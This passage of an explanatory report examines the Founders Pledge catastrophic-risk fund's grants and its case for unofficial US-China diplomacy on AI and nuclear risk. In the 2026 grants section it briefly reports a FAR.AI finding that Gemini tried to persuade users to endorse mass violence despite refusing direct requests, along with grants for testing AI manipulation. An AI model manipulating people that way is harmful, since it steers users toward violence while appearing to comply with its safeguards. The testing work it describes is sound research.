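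| Type of work | Mainly AI | Mainly nuclear | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic dialogues | $640,000 | $290,000 | $930,000 | 55% |
| Research and journalism | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 | 30% |
| Training and placements | $250,000 | none | $250,000 | 15% |
| Total | $990,000 | $690,000 | $1,680,000 | 100% |
| Share | 59% | 41% | 100% | |

Some grants could reasonably be classified under a different subject. Most of ACONA's members work on nuclear arms control, and moving it to the nuclear column would cut AI's share to 53%. If INHR and the Institute for Progress counted as biosecurity instead, biosecurity would have 21% and AI 38%, slightly less than nuclear work.

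The share that went to dialogues also depends on what counts as a dialogue. Brookings and Hoover used their grant to brief Americans, and the CNAS dialogue includes no rival power. Excluding those two grants leaves $630,000 for talks with Chinese or Russian experts, or 38% of the money granted that year.

None of the ten grants is mainly about military AI, although autonomous weapons featured prominently when Founders Pledge announced the fund in 2022. The subject comes up in ACONA's training, the CNS-AEI work on nuclear command and Brookings's talks on AI and national security. INHR's grant is the hardest to classify, because its dialogue deals mainly with military AI but the fund directed the grant to biology and advanced AI. Counting the whole grant as military AI would bring that subject's share to 12%.

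### The grants of 2026

In the first half of 2026 the fund turned to testing AI models and coordinating the organizations that work on AI policy. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organizations |
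| Apart Research | $200,000 | Further tests of manipulation |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications to protect Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | Public dashboard for comparing test results |

These grants total about $1.16 million. The fund gave about $965,000, and the Founders Pledge community gave the other $200,000, split equally between FAR.AI and Apart. Roughly two-thirds of the total went to testing, which had received nothing in 2025, and none went to a Track II dialogue.

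This was partly because the European Union's AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers over the most capable models on August 2, 2026, and Founders Pledge judged that the office lacked the means to test them for manipulation. FAR.AI had already shown that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for such material. Founders Pledge says Google then reduced this behavior by more than 50 percentage points. The fund's page dates the FAR.AI and Apart grants to June, so the money arrived two months or less before the office was due to gain its powers.

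The fund returned to supporting dialogues in October. Its page, as updated by November, lists three new grants totaling $250,000, including $100,000 to continue the Asilomar Dialogues on AI and nuclear risks with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the UN's disarmament research institute. The name suggests a link to an April 2026 conference at Asilomar, California, which produced the principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). This grant comes closer to military AI than any other 2025 grant, because the Berkeley lab studies AI in nuclear command and ways to reduce misunderstandings over military AI, according to Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*.

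Another $80,000 pays for talks with a Shanghai institute on how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war, and for a US-Russia exercise about a nuclear weapon designed to destroy satellites. The remaining $70,000 is for a study of an independent center to track objects in orbit. Such a center could help governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack.

The fund still supports diplomacy, but has put far less into it. The Asilomar and space talks account for about 15% of its known 2026 grants, compared with 55% for dialogues in 2025. This comparison is provisional because the fund's page shows only the latest grants, and others may be missing. In September 2026, Founders Pledge still described cooperation between great powers as the single idea uniting its work on catastrophic risks. The new emphasis on AI testing may reflect the European deadline or the change of managers.

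## Why did the fund put relations between great powers first, and how strong is the case?

Founders Pledge put relations between great powers first because it thinks rivalry among the United States, China and Russia makes nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters harder to prevent. It concludes that the three countries must cooperate to manage these dangers, and that unofficial talks are a cheap and neglected way to encourage that cooperation. It is easy to accept that rivalry does harm, but much harder to show that one more dialogue would reduce that harm.

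### From rivalry to diplomacy

Much of the argument rests on the security dilemma. When a state arms itself out of fear, its rival may think it is preparing to attack and arm in response. Both end up less safe, even if neither wanted a war. In his report on Track II diplomacy for Founders Pledge, Christian Ruhl gives the Soviet biological weapons program as an example. The United States renounced such weapons under President Nixon, but Soviet leaders apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked in the program and later defected, wrote that the Soviets took defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland as a sign of a hidden American program. Ruhl suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented the Soviet buildup. But the Soviets building these banned weapons also had a motive to believe the worst of the United States.

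AI may be especially prone to this kind of spiral because satellites can photograph missile silos but reveal little about software. A government that overestimates its rival's progress may rush its own systems into use.

In its current strategy, Founders Pledge calls cooperation between great powers "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology." That claim is too strong, even by the standard of the fund's own grants. A US stockpile of respirators, which the fund promoted in 2024, would protect Americans whatever China did. Ruhl points out that pathogens cross borders, that terrorists can buy synthetic DNA wherever the rules are weakest, and that one country's precautions can alarm another. Cooperation helps with such problems, which is reason enough to fund diplomacy, but diplomacy has to compete for money with useful measures that a country can take alone.

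Ruhl had applied similar reasoning to military AI before the fund began. In Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, which he also posted as *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), he argued that the largest organizations in the field focused on humanitarian objections to "killer robots." He thought they paid less attention to the danger that such weapons could start or widen a war between major powers. The weapons could do this, he argued, because AI speeds up military decisions, people trust machines too readily, and complex systems are more likely to cause accidents. Ruhl doubted that a ban was the most achievable solution. He recommended starting with the states most likely to use the weapons and seeking modest confidence-building measures, such as sharing information or giving notice of tests.

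The International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, the example in the fund's launch announcement, is a measure of this kind. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an exercise that shows why one might be useful. In the exercise, one country's weapon hits another's aircraft and kills the pilot, and the first country blames the algorithm. An American participant said the group quickly saw that nobody would believe this unless the country could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. The experts then drafted standards for testing and for investigating accidents. An agreement could settle such procedures in advance, but each side would still have to trust the other's investigators. In 2021, CNAS, which later ran the fund's project on autonomous incidents, called confidence-building measures "not a panacea."

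### Seven ways that talks might work

Ruhl sets out seven theories of change, or chains of steps that lead from a meeting to a safer policy. Four concern the help that private experts can give to overstretched governments:

- They can solve technical problems for which diplomats lack the time or knowledge. Ruhl calls this a "diplomatic subsidy."
- They can become a pool of people who understand both AI and US-China relations, and some may later work in government.
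- They can prepare official talks, for example by floating an idea so that officials can see how the other side reacts without risking embarrassment.
- They can keep talking when a new president loses interest, so that official diplomacy doesn't have to start over later.

The other three theories depend on passing information between governments. Regular meetings may correct each side's view of what the other wants and can do, which would ease the security dilemma. This can work even if participants are not entirely honest, because they also learn from who attends and who defers to whom. Ruhl cites Reuters reporting that Chinese delegates at Pacific Forum's nuclear talks offered assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, but he warns against taking such assurances at face value. He also declines to rely on psychological research, popular with organizers, that links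 contact between groups to lower prejudice, since it is unclear whether better relations between individuals improve relations between states.

Ruhl thinks the strongest theory of how talks help is that they can draw the attention of closed governments to a neglected danger. In Washington, a donor can pay think tanks and advocates to do this. In China, legal restrictions and suspicion of foreign influence make that difficult, and many donors would not want to fund groups tied to the party-state. A dialogue can reach Chinese experts who have access to their leaders.

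Ruhl argues that such experts can influence even an authoritarian government, drawing on Matthew Evangelista's history of Soviet scientists. Power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated that a scientist who won over the general secretary could prevail against the military and the arms industry. China modeled its party-state on the Soviet one, and Xi Jinping has centralized power further, but Ruhl admits that he doesn't know how far the comparison holds. Centralization can also work against a dialogue, because if the leader isn't interested, there are few other people to persuade.

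Finally, talks can create backchannels for a crisis. Participants who know each other can exchange warnings when official lines go unanswered. This matters because contact between the American and Chinese militaries is unreliable.

### The historical evidence

Ruhl says his report "only partly validates" these theories. He set out to explain how talks could work, and much of his evidence comes from people who organize or attend them.

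His best historical case is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. US-Soviet talks on banning nuclear tests had stalled because the governments needed a way to tell secret tests from earthquakes, but the Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its territory. Pugwash participants proposed "black box" seismic detectors instead. President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

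The governments never used the boxes. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 still allowed underground tests, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. The scientists' proposal may have kept negotiations moving, as Ruhl argues, but the governments reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which resemble earthquakes and were the problem the scientists had tried to solve.

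Pugwash's influence on other treaties is hard to establish. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the meetings and the organization's complex structure among the obstacles to research. Ruhl adds that self-promotion makes some claims about unofficial talks hard to evaluate. Pugwash is also one of the most celebrated dialogues, so it is a poor guide to what an average one achieves. It began when American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss security, whereas American and Chinese experts now have several.

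Ruhl's main example of a crisis backchannel is from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military feared an American attack. A former policymaker who was then at the Pentagon told him that Chinese officials had signaled their alarm through unofficial dialogues. The message reached the Pentagon's leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming.

Other accounts support parts of this story. Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis* reports that the defense secretary, Mark Esper, had his staff send China a private reassurance before General Milley called his counterpart. The Pentagon later confirmed the Chinese fears in a report to Congress, according to Mediaite's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War*. But a former White House official told The Washington Times (2021) that senior officials had not known of any intelligence about such fears. Ruhl cites only his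 one interview for the role of unofficial talks. If his source is right, the warning came through those talks, but responding to it required official channels.

Ruhl also cites one of the few statistical studies, Böhmelt (2010), *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, which compared official and unofficial mediation across many conflicts. Official mediation tended to work better than unofficial, but combining the two could work better than either alone. Ruhl puts the combination at 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. If that refers to the success rate, a 40% rate would rise to 48%.

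Ruhl calls this weak evidence. Unofficial mediators may choose easier disputes, and parties that want a settlement may welcome more mediators. Böhmelt corrected for the fact that mediated conflicts are not a random sample, but that correction doesn't necessarily account for why unofficial mediators joined some efforts and not others. Mediation also differs from most of what the fund supports. A mediator helps settle an existing conflict, while American and Chinese AI experts mostly discuss accidents and misuse that haven't happened yet.

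### The Biden-Xi pledge

A more relevant case is the pledge by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who led the American side in talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, explained in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that experts in the talks had found before the pledge that they agreed on this aim. Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, so the talks had the kind of government connection that Ruhl considers essential.

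Matt Lerner writes in Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* that the GCR Fund paid for US-China AI dialogues that "preceded" the pledge, which he calls the product of years of patient work. He does not say which dialogues. If they include the Brookings talks, the fund was a minor supporter of those talks. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) credits the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation for the funding, and Kahl said the dialogue would not have been possible without Minderoo.

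The talks may still have helped, because they gave both sides years to discuss the principle before their presidents endorsed it. But the two governments could have reached the same position without the talks. Xiao Qian, who has taken part for Tsinghua since the beginning, said that the talks had met their original goals of communication and mutual understanding, but that tension between the two countries had limited their progress.

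### Are the talks cheap and neglected?

Ruhl estimates that a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, including the venue and briefings before and after. He defends good hotels, business-class flights and subsidized drinks because they attract senior people, who often speak more frankly at the bar than in the meeting. He thinks the cost of a session compares well with that of the research and roundtables advocates use to reach the same officials.

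But one session rarely achieves much, and Ruhl favors supporting the same group over several years. At his prices, the 14 rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks would cost $1.4 million to $4.2 million, although some took place online and were probably cheaper. A sustained dialogue could therefore cost as much as all the fund's grants in a typical year, or more.

Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give just $1 million to $4 million a year to backchannel diplomacy involving the United States, but it does not explain how it arrived at this range. At Ruhl's prices, that amount would pay for 3 to 40 sessions. The fund put $930,000 into dialogues in 2025, or 23% to 93% of the estimate. This included $630,000 for talks with Chinese or Russian experts, or 16% to 63% of the estimate.

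The low end of the estimate is probably too low. Inter Mediate received about $400,000 from other members of the nuclear consortium. Together with the fund's own grants for dialogues, that comes to $1.33 million. This is only a rough check, because the grants may cover more than one year and part of Inter Mediate's work concerns relations between China and India. Even the top of the range is small compared with what governments spend on defense, so the claim that donors neglect this work is plausible.

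However, a shortage of money doesn't mean that more dialogues are needed. Some have run for years. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) reports that one on the digital economy held its eighth round in October 2025. When Founders Pledge planned the Conclave, it found that organizers kept inviting the same few Chinese experts. If that continues, a new dialogue may compete for their time. Ruhl doesn't settle how many dialogues are enough. The case for more funding is strongest where a subject or a group of countries has no regular forum.

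### Objections and replies

Critics worry that these meetings help foreign spies. One person told Ruhl that some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Ruhl replies that the meetings are partly meant to produce reports to the other government, since a reassurance is useful only if it reaches officials. A participant in the talks in Thailand made the same argument to DefenseScoop, adding that intelligence reports may reach officials faster.

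This works for statements about intentions, but sharing technical knowledge can be risky. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, says in its brief *Topics for track IIs* that talks on advanced AI could spread information with military uses or reveal how capable a country's systems are. It recommends subjects unlikely to do either. Ruhl also advises organizers to rule out some topics.

Participants may also lie. If they exaggerate their country's military capabilities, the talks could speed up the arms race they were meant to slow. Ruhl suggests demanding evidence, debriefing participants and comparing claims made in different dialogues, which is one practical argument for the Conclave. These checks will be weakest for claims about AI, which outsiders often cannot verify. Suspicion alone can also do damage. The KGB and East Germany's Stasi placed agents in Western peace movements, and a Reagan administration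 official described Pugwash's leaders as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse."

Badly run talks can interfere with official diplomacy, so Ruhl wants organizers to keep their governments informed. American organizers also have a legal reason to be careful, because the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorized negotiations with foreign governments a crime.

Ruhl thinks some dialogues lean slightly liberal, which could reduce their influence under a Republican administration. He recommends including more conservatives, partly because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. The fund's 2025 grants involving AEI and the Hoover Institution fit this advice.

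According to an article on the website China-US Focus, most participants in recent AI dialogues have been foreign policy and military specialists, with few technical experts or people from industry. That weakens the claim that such talks give governments technical knowledge they lack.

The results of unofficial talks are hard to measure, partly by design. In the Brookings podcast, David Edelman said that such talks let governments explore ideas with "total deniability." Governments that value deniability are unlikely to say where they got an idea. His colleague Ryan Hass added that progress is uneven, with jumps after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. Both points are plausible, but someone could also use them to excuse a dialogue that never achieves anything. A funder can at least check whether the meetings took place, who came and which officials the participants briefed afterward.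 Ruhl wants grantees to plan such briefings, though he has not settled how to hold grantees accountable over several years.

Outside evaluators offer little help in judging the case. Giving What We Can does not assess individual charities itself, and it no longer recommends the fund. As of September 2025 it still listed the fund as a supported program, a much weaker status than a recommendation, for work on important problems that takes "a reasonably promising approach."

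### Official US-China talks on AI

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS. The governments called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," after Trump's preferred term for AI. In September the White House announced more details, including a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

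When officials are talking, they have less need of private experts to maintain contact or carry urgent messages. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that unofficial talks are valuable but no substitute for direct ones.

Official talks can fail, though. The US and Chinese governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because they arrived with different expectations. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says it stalled because political and technical delegates were poorly matched. Private talks beforehand could help avoid both problems by settling an agenda and identifying the right experts.

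The new dialogue also gives private experts somewhere to send their ideas. Officials still have to decide what counts as an AI incident, and participants in the talks that DefenseScoop covered have spent years on similar questions about weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the fund's 2024 grantees, proposed that the governments start with how to test AI models for extreme risks. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular, narrowly scoped meetings based on earlier military talks between the two countries. Elmgren joined the April 2026 trip to China with Steven Kelly of IST, another of the fund's grantees.

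These connections do not show that the fund helped bring about the official dialogue. Berkowitz doesn't mention unofficial talks, and reports that in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. Lawfare also published an earlier proposal for a US-China AI hotline.

The closest claim of influence comes from an anonymous participant in the talks in Thailand, who told DefenseScoop that Biden and Xi probably would not have taken up AI at their earlier summit in November 2023 without Track II dialogues. Participants have an interest in believing this. The GCR Fund was also barely a year old at the time, so its money probably made little difference.

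Officials may also want less from the talks than Founders Pledge does. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns against enforceable limits on AI, on the grounds that they could let other countries catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise favor exchanging technical practices over negotiating a deal. Official talks on those terms could prevent some misunderstandings without slowing the race for more powerful AI.

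The new dialogue also leaves out Russia, so it does little to reduce the need for Pacific Forum's three-way nuclear talks.
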